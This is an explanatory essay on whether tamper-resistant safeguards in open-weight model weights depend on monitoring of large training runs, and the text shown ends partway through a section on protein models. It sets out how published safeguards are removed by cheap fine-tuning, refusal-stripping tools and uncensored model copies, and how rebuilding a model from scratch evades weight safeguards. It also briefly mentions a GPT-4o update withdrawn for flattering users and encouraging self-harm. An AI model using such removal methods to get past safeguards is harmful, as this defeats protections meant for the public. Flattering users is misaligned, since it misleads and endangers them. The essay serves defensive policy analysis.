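# Tamper-Resistant Model Weights and the Monitoring of Large Training Runs: Does Each Need the Other?

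## What is the from-scratch loophole?

The from-scratch loophole is the option of training an equivalent model without safeguards instead of trying to remove the safeguards from an existing one. It concerns open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer may teach such a model to refuse dangerous requests, or keep dangerous subjects out of its training data. Since at least 2022, researchers have looked for ways to make these safeguards hold when someone else trains the model further. But the safeguards do not stop anyone with enough computing hardware to train their own model, though most people do not have that much. This is the basis for the argument that durable safeguards matter only if an authority also monitors large training runs.

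### Weights and training

A language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text through a very long calculation. The fixed numbers in that calculation are the model's parameters, or weights, and a mid-sized model has several billion of them. They start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage.

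Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a relatively small set of new data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to teach the assistant what to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again on different data. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

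The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives people access only through its own interface. As the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains, the developer can then update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

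Shipping a filter alongside the weights doesn't help much either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes defences built into the model from external "scaffolding", such as a program that scans requests and answers, and notes that users can trivially switch the scaffolding off. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) points out that removing the filter meant deleting a few lines of code, and cites a Reddit tutorial that promised to do it in five seconds. A safeguard against misuse by someone who has the weights must therefore be built into the weights themselves, which fine-tuning changes.

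### Measuring a training run

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. For most language models a simple estimate of the total works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, takes about twice as many, or four.

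The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, trained its open-weight model Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the same figure. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform close to 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves between 20 and 60 percent of a chip's peak. At 40 percent, training Qwen3-8B would take about 137 years on one H100, or 25 days on 2,000 of them.

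The estimate is rough but usable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Erben and colleagues got 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a fuller calculation. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate counts only the parameters used on each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the much smaller Qwen3-8B took.

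Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch. One late stage in the making of Tülu 405B, a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 3.1 405B, used about 150 million tokens and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. This stage was part of a developer's work, not an attack, but it shows the scale of the gap that tamper-resistance researchers are trying to close.

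### Two measures that miss each other

Tamper resistance is how much effort someone holding the weights needs to undo a safeguard built into them. The removal cost is that effort measured in compute or money. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a 2026 essay on AI and biological weapons, compares the task to giving someone a clock and a toolkit and expecting them never to move the hands to a certain number. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. They can also train the model against simulated tampering attempts. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes this method, which aims to stop even adversaries with large compute budgets. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so the practical hope is to make the work hard enough.

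Compute monitoring is the set of rules and techniques an authority uses to learn who is running large training jobs or holds large amounts of AI hardware. Chips are better suited to this than data or know-how. They are physical goods that an inspector can identify and count, and their supply chain has several bottlenecks, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a design in which software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records that let inspectors match each snapshot to a declared training run, and governments would track the chip supply so that nobody could secretly stockpile hardware. The design deliberately excludes consumer devices.

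That exemption is sensible, but it lets small jobs escape monitoring. Henderson and colleagues made the same point about American export controls on AI chips, which may hold back pretraining but do not necessarily stop small-scale adaptation once the weights are available, since people can adapt even very large models on commodity hardware. So monitoring of this kind covers pretraining but largely misses fine-tuning. Tamper resistance can make fine-tuning harder, but it does not stop someone from pretraining a separate model.

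### Self-destructing models

The loophole was there in the first statement of the goal. Henderson and colleagues wanted models that would be so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". They wrote the standard of success as a subtraction:

compute saved = compute needed starting from random weights − compute needed starting from the released weights

Both terms refer to reaching the same performance on the harmful task. An ordinary pretrained model saves its user a great deal over training from scratch, while a perfect self-destructing model saves nothing, so an attacker may as well start with random weights. The paper also defines a parallel measure for data, which is how much better the released model performs than a random one when both are given the same few examples. Under either measure, this kind of defence cannot make a harmful capability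 harder to acquire than training from scratch, which the attacker would have had to do if the developer had never released the model.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, simulates an attack at every training step by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for several steps. It then adjusts the original weights so that this attack would have worked poorly, while preserving performance on a permitted task. In a modest test using BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies, they tried to stop the model from identifying a person's gender while keeping its ability to identify the person's profession. They first had to replace the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random model passed 90 percent accuracy after ten examples.

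The attacker got 50 attempts at finding good fine-tuning settings, and the whole search was run six times. The blocked model ended up about as poor at the gender task as a randomly initialized one, even though its training simulated only 16 steps of an attack and the real attack ran for as many as 1,000. An older technique, which strips out information without simulating any fine-tuning, made no visible difference. These results measure how much data an attacker needs. Measuring compute, which is what matters for the loophole, was left to later work. Starting from scratch takes little compute for a task this simple. For a capability that rests on broad knowledge and fluent language, a randomly initialized model would need something like full pretraining before it could compete, so blocking could force an attacker to use far more compute.

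### The exchange of June 2024

In June 2024 Domenic Rosati, a researcher at Dalhousie University, set the same aim for large language models under the name "training-time domain authorization". A domain is a set of behaviours, such as fraud or help with weapons development. The defender changes the weights once, before release, and then loses all access to the model. After that, training the model towards the forbidden domain should be impossible, or at least hard or expensive. Rosati credited the work on self-destructing models with introducing the problem.

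A commenter asked what attack budget Rosati had in mind. The tests so far had used a single pass over 10,000 examples, which is trivial compared with pretraining. The commenter thought that open-source enthusiasts trying to unlock a model could have a budget of a million dollars or more, and that for China or a large terrorist group, defenders should probably assume 1 to 10 percent of the cost of training the model from scratch. The commenter saw no promising way to stop attackers that well funded.

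Rosati agreed that the attacks had been very small, and added that defences of this sort would not affect groups able to train a model from scratch. Rosati still thought it worth stopping attackers at every budget below that level. In Rosati's scenario, future models cost billions or trillions of dollars to train, and compute governance makes it possible to trace whether anyone is training one from scratch. A defence that pushed an attacker's costs up towards the cost of training from scratch would then be quite valuable.

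The commenter's doubt and Rosati's concession concern different attackers. Someone with only a tenth of the compute or money needed to train an equally capable model from scratch, without the safeguarded weights, cannot do so. If that attacker gets past the safeguard, it was too weak, and monitoring for from-scratch training would not have made it stronger. In Rosati's scenario, monitoring is relevant only to attackers with enough resources to train from scratch.

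Rosati's group kept to this division of labour. Its follow-up post, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, calls a model strongly resistant if no amount of harmful fine-tuning makes it harmful, and weakly resistant if making it harmful takes at least a set number of training steps. The post assumes that most attackers can't afford to train a frontier model, and says compute governance is "more appropriate" for organisations that can. By February 2026, excluding attackers with that kind of budget had become part of the standard set-up. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out, along with attackers who can distil the model, that is, train another one on its outputs. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* warns that resistance counts only up to the price of training the same model from scratch,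 and that this price is falling.

### The claim, and who it concerns

The claim to be tested is that resistance to fine-tuning matters only when monitoring deters attackers from rebuilding the model from scratch. Rosati made a weaker claim, that a defence has value against everyone who cannot afford to rebuild and that monitoring would add value against the attackers with the most resources. The stronger claim holds only if the attackers who cannot rebuild are unimportant or have some way to benefit from those who can.

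Most individuals could not rebuild a model from scratch, and many would not attack one either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Rosati and colleagues likewise distinguish a "safety regime", which aims to prevent accidental misuse and limit the developer's liability, from a "security regime" with determined opponents. The loophole hardly arises in the safety regime because nobody is trying to get around the safeguards.

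Small groups, including terrorist cells, have motive and some money, and they don't need to do the technical work themselves. In a pilot test of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center found almost no guardrails in "abliterated" models, which are copies of open-weight models that someone has already altered to remove their tendency to refuse.

Companies can train a comparable model from scratch. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips and that Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. A company is unlikely to commit bioterrorism, but it may well train such a model for ordinary commercial reasons and publish it without a durable safeguard. States can also train one, and they are harder to deter because a government would itself do the monitoring within its own borders.

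Models that companies and states release then become available to everybody else. Henderson and colleagues made this point about access restrictions, which malicious actors can avoid by switching to an equally capable model if one is openly available. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore assumes that developers will soon stop releasing models above a certain capability without safety guards, an assumption it calls "maybe too" strong. An individual who could never afford a training run can still use the loophole once somebody else has paid to rebuild the model from scratch and posted the result.

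## When does a safeguard on open weights depend on compute monitoring?

An attacker who wants a capability that a safeguard suppresses will usually take the cheapest way to get it. The prices of the attacker's options therefore determine whether the safeguard depends on compute monitoring. A short formula can compare these prices. The formula is an original illustration, and its dollar figures are invented.

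attacker's cost = the smallest of T, R + pL, and A

T is the cost of removing the safeguard, and R is the cost of training an equivalent model without the safeguarded weights. Monitoring adds pL to R, where p is the chance that an authority detects the training run and L is the attacker's resulting loss in dollars. A is the cost of the cheapest remaining option, such as hiring an expert or tricking a closed model into helping.

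*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts a price on A by estimating what a budget-conscious attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, a prompt that reliably gets past a closed model's safeguards, in areas such as chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would lower A. If A is low, neither tamper resistance nor monitoring achieves much, because the attacker can get past a closed model's safeguards instead. The cases below assume that A is high.

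### Three safeguards and one rebuild cost

Suppose that rebuilding costs $10 million and that, where monitoring exists, a rebuilder has a 50 percent chance of being detected and losing $40 million. Monitoring then adds $20 million to the expected cost.

| Removal cost | Attacker's choice without monitoring | Attacker's choice with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Remove the safeguard for $200 | Remove the safeguard for $200 |
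| $1 million | Remove the safeguard for $1 million | Remove the safeguard for $1 million |
| $50 million | Rebuild for $10 million | Rebuild for an expected $30 million |

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that undoing the most durable published safeguard on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about $200 of compute. Monitoring for large training runs would not catch this attack even if it covered every data centre in the world, because the attacker has no reason to start such a run.

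Replacing a safeguard that costs $200 to remove with one that costs $1 million to remove raises the attacker's cost 5,000-fold, even without compute monitoring. Monitoring would add nothing, because training an equivalent model from scratch would cost $10 million, and the attacker would remove the safeguard instead.

If removing a safeguard costs $50 million and rebuilding costs $10 million, the attacker will rebuild, so the last $40 million of resistance adds no protection. Strengthening the safeguard wouldn't change this, but monitoring can help by making rebuilding more expensive. An expected penalty of $20 million raises the cost of rebuilding to $30 million, so half of that unused resistance now adds protection. Once the penalty reaches $40 million, both routes cost the same, and further monitoring adds no protection.

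So tamper resistance is meaningful without monitoring up to the rebuild cost, and only resistance beyond that depends on monitoring.

The 5,000-fold figure overstates the safeguard's effect, because an attack requires more than the model. If materials and laboratory work cost another $500,000 however the attacker gets the model, the $1 million safeguard only triples the total cost. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* similarly argues that people who can pay to make and weaponise a pathogen may not be deterred by having to spend $10,000 to break a safeguard.

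It may also be hard to make removing a safeguard cost more than rebuilding the model. Pretraining covers much material that an attacker doesn't need, while fine-tuning can concentrate on the dangerous subject. The same essay therefore argues that the practical maximum cost of removal could be much lower than the full cost of training. In that case, little of the resistance would be idle, because removal would still cost less than rebuilding. However, an attacker needs to match only the dangerous capability, and a smaller specialised model that costs less to train might be enough.

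Rebuilding also gets cheaper over time. The essay gives two rates of decline: a factor of 1.4 a year from better hardware alone, and 4.2 a year if better algorithms are included. If better algorithms help only people who train from scratch, the $1 million removal cost and the $10 million rebuild cost would meet at about $490,000 after roughly two years. A safeguard that needed no monitoring when the model came out would then start to need it. (The essay itself applies the same rate to both costs, in which case they would never meet.) Monitoring may also be weaker by then, because smaller training runs are easier to hide from an authority that looks for big ones, as Kembery (2024) points out in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*.

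### Monitoring depends on safeguards too

Tamper resistance is useful whether or not anyone monitors training. Each dollar it adds to the cost of removing a safeguard helps, until removal costs as much as rebuilding the capability. Monitoring is useful only once removal costs more than rebuilding. If a capability is already public in weakly protected weights, monitoring depends on tamper resistance more than the reverse. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on American policy, similarly concludes that the US government cannot effectively restrict the global spread of advanced capabilities once developers have published the weights.

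Monitoring still matters for capabilities that no public model has. An attacker who wants one of those can't get it by removing a public model's safeguards and must train a model, which monitoring makes harder. Controls on chips can also limit how many copies of a public model someone runs. That might hamper a large automated hacking campaign, but not someone who wants written instructions for a weapon and help with laboratory mistakes, since one copy is enough for that.

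Security economists would recognise this as a weakest-link problem. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the lowest effort or on the highest. Here the developer determines how hard the safeguard is to remove, the government determines how risky it is to rebuild the model, and the attacker takes whichever route is easier. Varian also warns that people tend to shirk when they contribute voluntarily to a public good such as reliability. That could happen here, because a developer can argue that durable safeguards are pointless while anyone is free to rebuild the model, and a government can argue that monitoring is pointless while anyone can download weights with the safeguards removed. If both act on these arguments, attackers will still be able to use either route.

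Guarding several routes at once takes a lot of resources. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) surveys games in which two sides divide their resources among several contests. In its weakest-link game, the defender does best by spreading effort evenly over every vulnerability, while the attacker puts everything into one picked at random. To have an even chance of keeping the attacker out, the defender needs at least the attacker's resources multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities, or three times as much when there are three routes. But the game assumes that all the vulnerabilities are equally exposed. When one route costs the attacker $200 and another costs $10 million, it makes more sense for the defender to strengthen the $200 route until it is no longer the cheapest.

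*The Weakest Link Fallacy* objects that properly designed secure systems are not chains. Engineers build them with spare capacity, as they do planes, so that one failure is not fatal. This is a good description of measures that guard the same route. Data filtering and training against simulated attacks can back each other up within one set of weights, and a DNA synthesis company that screens its orders obstructs an attacker whichever model they use. Tamper resistance and compute monitoring cannot back each other up because they guard different routes.

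### Which attackers does monitoring deter?

Someone with $10,000 cannot afford a $10 million rebuild, so only the safeguard matters. It will stop this person if removing it costs $1 million, but not if removing it costs $200.

Compute may be the smallest of a small group's costs, however. To fine-tune a filtered model, the group needs documents on the subject that the developer filtered out, and good ones are expensive. WMDP, a collection of questions and documents that serves as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, a thousand times the compute cost of the cheapest safeguard in the table. Real weapons data might be even harder to assemble.

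Attackers also need skill, but automation is reducing how much. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that AI companies are trying to build models that can do machine-learning engineering, which is what an attacker would need help with. Simpler tools have already made it easier to remove a model's refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that this took a working knowledge of the model's internals until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the job to a single command. The number of new "uncensored" models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Such tools remove only trained refusals, though, and cannot give a model knowledge it never learned.

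The need for skilled people will probably limit the rebuild route for longer. Pretraining a large model takes people who can prepare trillions of tokens and keep a large cluster running for weeks. A group with $10 million and no engineers would struggle to do it even if nobody were monitoring compute.

A terrorist group with both money and engineers is a harder case. Its members may expect to die or go to prison anyway, so they may attach little weight to L. Monitoring then adds almost nothing to the expected cost of rebuilding, however likely detection is. It can still work if the authority shuts the training run down. Suppose the authority stops each attempt with probability p, and each failed attempt wastes the full rebuild cost. On average the group needs 1/(1 − p) attempts, so its expected cost becomes:

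expected cost of one successful rebuild = R / (1 − p)

With R at $10 million, this comes to $20 million if the authority stops half of all attempts and $100 million if it stops nine in ten. Against this group, the authority has to find the run before it finishes, because no punishment afterwards would make up for finding it late.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction between states and rogue actors, their term for terrorists and small pariah states. They think threats can constrain the intentions of major powers. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from covert tampering to missile strikes on data centres. Rogue actors are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what these actors can do.

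One of their proposals is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could also verify their own location and switch themselves off in the wrong country. In the formula, these measures raise the cost of rebuilding, even for people who do not fear punishment, because they make the hardware hard to get.

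Hendrycks and colleagues rely on keeping the weights secret. They write that weights capable of helping to build weapons of mass destruction are "irreversibly proliferated" once public, so they suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would keep such models on their own servers, behind filters and customer identity checks. This plan controls both chips and weights, but it does not need tamper-resistant weights as long as every developer able to train such a model complies.

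A state can easily afford to rebuild a model and would not punish itself, so any penalty has to come from other states. The threat of sabotage is unlikely to serve as that penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss sabotage of projects that could upset the balance of power, and a $10 million training run would hardly justify an attack on a data centre. They also consider it implausible to secure weights against the most capable states, and suggest that a public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build bioweapons. If they are right, tamper resistance and monitoring do little to restrain major powers, but major powers are not the main reason to want either.

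Companies are the easiest to deter. They own visible data centres, depend on a few chip suppliers and have a lot to lose, so even a modest chance of detection is a serious risk for them. But monitoring deters a company only if the law forbids something it wants to do, and training a model for ordinary commercial reasons is legal.

### Uncertain costs and partial success

The formula assumes that T is known, but a developer knows only the resources needed for the best attack tried so far. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests of fine-tuning alone are incomplete, because someone running the model may be able to get around a safeguard with fewer resources and without any training.

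Measurements of tamper resistance may also be misleading. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compared a model trained on filtered data with an ordinary one. The ordinary model took 125 updates to reach 60 percent accuracy on the suppressed material, and the filtered model took 150. The ordinary model was then rescaled, which changed how its weights represented what it knew without removing any information. After that it took 225 updates, more than the filtered model had needed. Rescaling the filtered model lowered its number to 125. Because such an easy change can make a model look more or less resistant, some measured resistance may have little to do with what the model knows. If an attacker can reverse the change just as easily, removing the safeguard takes less effort than the test suggests.

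A mistake about T is also hard to correct, because the weights have already been released. A government that monitors training runs too loosely can at least tighten its monitoring for the next one.

Capability also returns gradually. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* acknowledges that a safeguard doesn't break at one clear moment, and that researchers disagree about how to tell whether a model has a dangerous capability. T and R are therefore better treated as curves that give the cost of reaching each level of capability. An attacker might recover half of the lost performance for $10,000 and need $5 million for the rest. A weaker model also costs less to rebuild. The same safeguard could therefore depend on monitoring at one level of capability but not at another.

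### When one attacker publishes the result

Although the discussion so far has assumed that each attacker removes the safeguard separately, the first to succeed can publish the modified weights, and everyone else then only has to download them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release.

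The music and film industries faced this problem long before AI developers did. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 Microsoft paper by Biddle, England and colleagues, assumes that some fraction of users, possibly experts, will overcome any copy protection on a widely distributed work. Other users then copy the unprotected version from them, so copy protection has to stop even the most capable user. The paper sets aside military and industrial secrets, which their owners do not give to millions of anonymous people. Its argument therefore fits open weights, which are released to the public as songs are, better than closed weights, which are kept like those secrets.

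Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, most of them in formats that run on consumer hardware. The copies are spread over many accounts and sites, so a model remains available after its original is deleted. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The counts are approximate, because a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

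There is plenty of demand for uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of their use in cybercrime, identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average, and even the tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million downloads.

Because weights can be republished, a safeguard that costs $1 million to remove stops someone with $10,000 only until a person or company with $1 million removes it and posts the result. One published rebuild would likewise serve everybody. This is the best argument that tamper resistance means little without monitoring.

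However, the evidence on republication comes almost entirely from safeguards that cost very little to remove. In the 10a Labs data, 61 percent of the people and groups who made uncensored models published only one. Such hobbyists would be unlikely to spend $1 million removing a safeguard and then give away the result. One commercial AI service has already paid a prolific producer to make an uncensored model, and other people then made 73 further copies of it. But a terrorist group that had paid to remove a model's safeguards would have good reason to keep the result secret.

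The spread of copies may also be easier to slow than their production. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. Biddle and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central server, where a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files and were therefore good targets for legal action. Hosting sites could pressure the busiest accounts, but so far they have done little. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had labeled only about 17 percent of the uncensored models as not for all audiences.

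Companies give away models that cost millions of dollars to train. If one model's safeguard costs $1 million to remove, the most likely way around it is therefore a comparable model from another developer, with a safeguard that costs $200 to remove. That developer would have no reason to hide the training run, so monitoring would easily find it. But finding it would help only if the authority could also require a durable safeguard or stop the release.

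## How much does it cost to undo the best safeguards?

On the models tested so far, undoing the most durable published safeguards costs between a few cents and about $200 in computing time. A real attack would cost more, because the attacker also needs suitable data and some skill, and the tested models are mostly small. But all the measured costs are far below the cost of pretraining the same model, and monitoring large training runs adds no protection at these prices. The safeguards differ mainly in whether they hide knowledge that the model still has or keep the model from learning it.

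### Refusals and simulated attacks

Trained refusals are very easy to remove. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pair. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a specific and convincing answer. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a badly damaged model may answer every request but give little useful help. All 21 models ended with scores above 0.74.

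Larger models did no better. In a preliminary test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on only 64 examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, so users can remove a safeguard without meaning to.

In 2024 *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* tried to fix this with a method known as TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at a chosen subject. The developer then trains the model against simulated attacks, as with the self-destructing models of 2022. The aim is to make a weighted sum as small as possible:

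a × (attacker's success after a simulated attack) + b × (damage to harmless abilities)

A larger *a* puts more weight on resistance, and a larger *b* puts more on usefulness.

How the attacker's success was measured mattered a great deal. The self-destructing models were trained to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When the TAR researchers tried this on larger models, the error rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then fell back. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next words.

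"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against up to 28 attacks and reported resistance for as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. An older method used for comparison had cut accuracy on biosecurity questions from 70.5 to 33.2 percent, but fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 60.1 percent on average.

TAR's results did not hold up well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later groups found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues tested the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, but its score on the general knowledge test had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. Answers in the wrong format explain 8 percentage points of that drop. When they applied TAR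 themselves to three models, the average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve on the other two.

Casper and colleagues observed that inventors of defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last for several hundred. Several hundred steps on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters probably cost a few dollars.

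### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning can make a model behave as if it had never known a subject, yet further training quickly brings the knowledge back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why with a small model of 100 million parameters trained on English and Korean. They fine-tuned it until its outputs on both languages almost perfectly matched those of a second model trained only on English. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster, because its weights still held much of what it had learned.

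A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This suggests that a developer can make unlearning last by having the original model unlearn the subject and then distilling it into a fresh model, which does not inherit the knowledge left in the old weights.

Distilling into a completely fresh model costs nearly as much as training from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which they call UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it, and then repairs the damage by distillation:

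damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model the developer discards. At α = 0 the model is unchanged. When α and β are both 1, the model starts again from random weights. More damage takes more compute to repair but leaves less hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. In the Korean test, resistance rose roughly in line with the compute spent, and even α = 0.2 raised it noticeably. In a similar test with multiplication and division, α had to be at least 0.55.

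At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires examining all of it. That is useful for a developer that has already trained its model, but it is still expensive. Applying UNDO to a model that cost $10 million to train would cost another $6 million to $8 million.

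The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, and tested it on WMDP, the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but it scored 4.88 percent lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar tradeoff between slower relearning and general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they trained the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining used.

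Lee and colleagues did not measure the cost of full recovery, because their longest attacks in the small-model tests ran for only 500 steps. But they treat retraining on filtered data as the standard for UNDO to match, so the cost of undoing a data filter is a reasonable guide to the most protection UNDO could provide.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Any document containing fewer than two terms goes straight into the training data, and about 92 percent of documents pass this way. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which identifies those that are really about hazardous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged.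 Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1 percent to the compute needed for training.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on WMDP biology questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43 percent right and the strictly filtered one 35 percent, where random guessing gets 25 percent. On a version that did not show the options side by side, the filtered model did no better than chance. It scored 43.2 percent on general knowledge, compared with 44.9 percent for the unfiltered model.

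O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 biology papers from the WMDP collection. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, a longer attack than any they could find in comparable earlier work. They judged the filtered models more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text.

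O'Brien and colleagues say that the filtered models resisted attacks of up to 305 million tokens, but they do not say how many tokens full recovery takes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result as recovery at 305 million tokens. The safer interpretation is that the figure is the length of the attack.

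The price of that attack is also slightly unclear. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four attack runs, which makes a single run close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50. A rough calculation supports them:

6 × 6.86 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about nine hours on one chip at 40 percent of its peak speed. If the 17 hours covered only one run, the cost would be about $170, close to the $200 estimate in *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. Either way, it is small compared with the cost of pretraining, which was about $63,000 for 15,600 hours on H100 chips at $4 an hour.

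A tenfold increase in the number of steps therefore adds less protection than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, at a cost of perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain dangers. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with any request.

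Some safeguards also fail against methods that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found this for three open-weight models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard.

### Full recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues measured full recovery more directly, using protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a safeguard.

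The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, they trained one version on unfiltered data and others on data without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering worked as intended, lowering the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and leaving it about the same for others.

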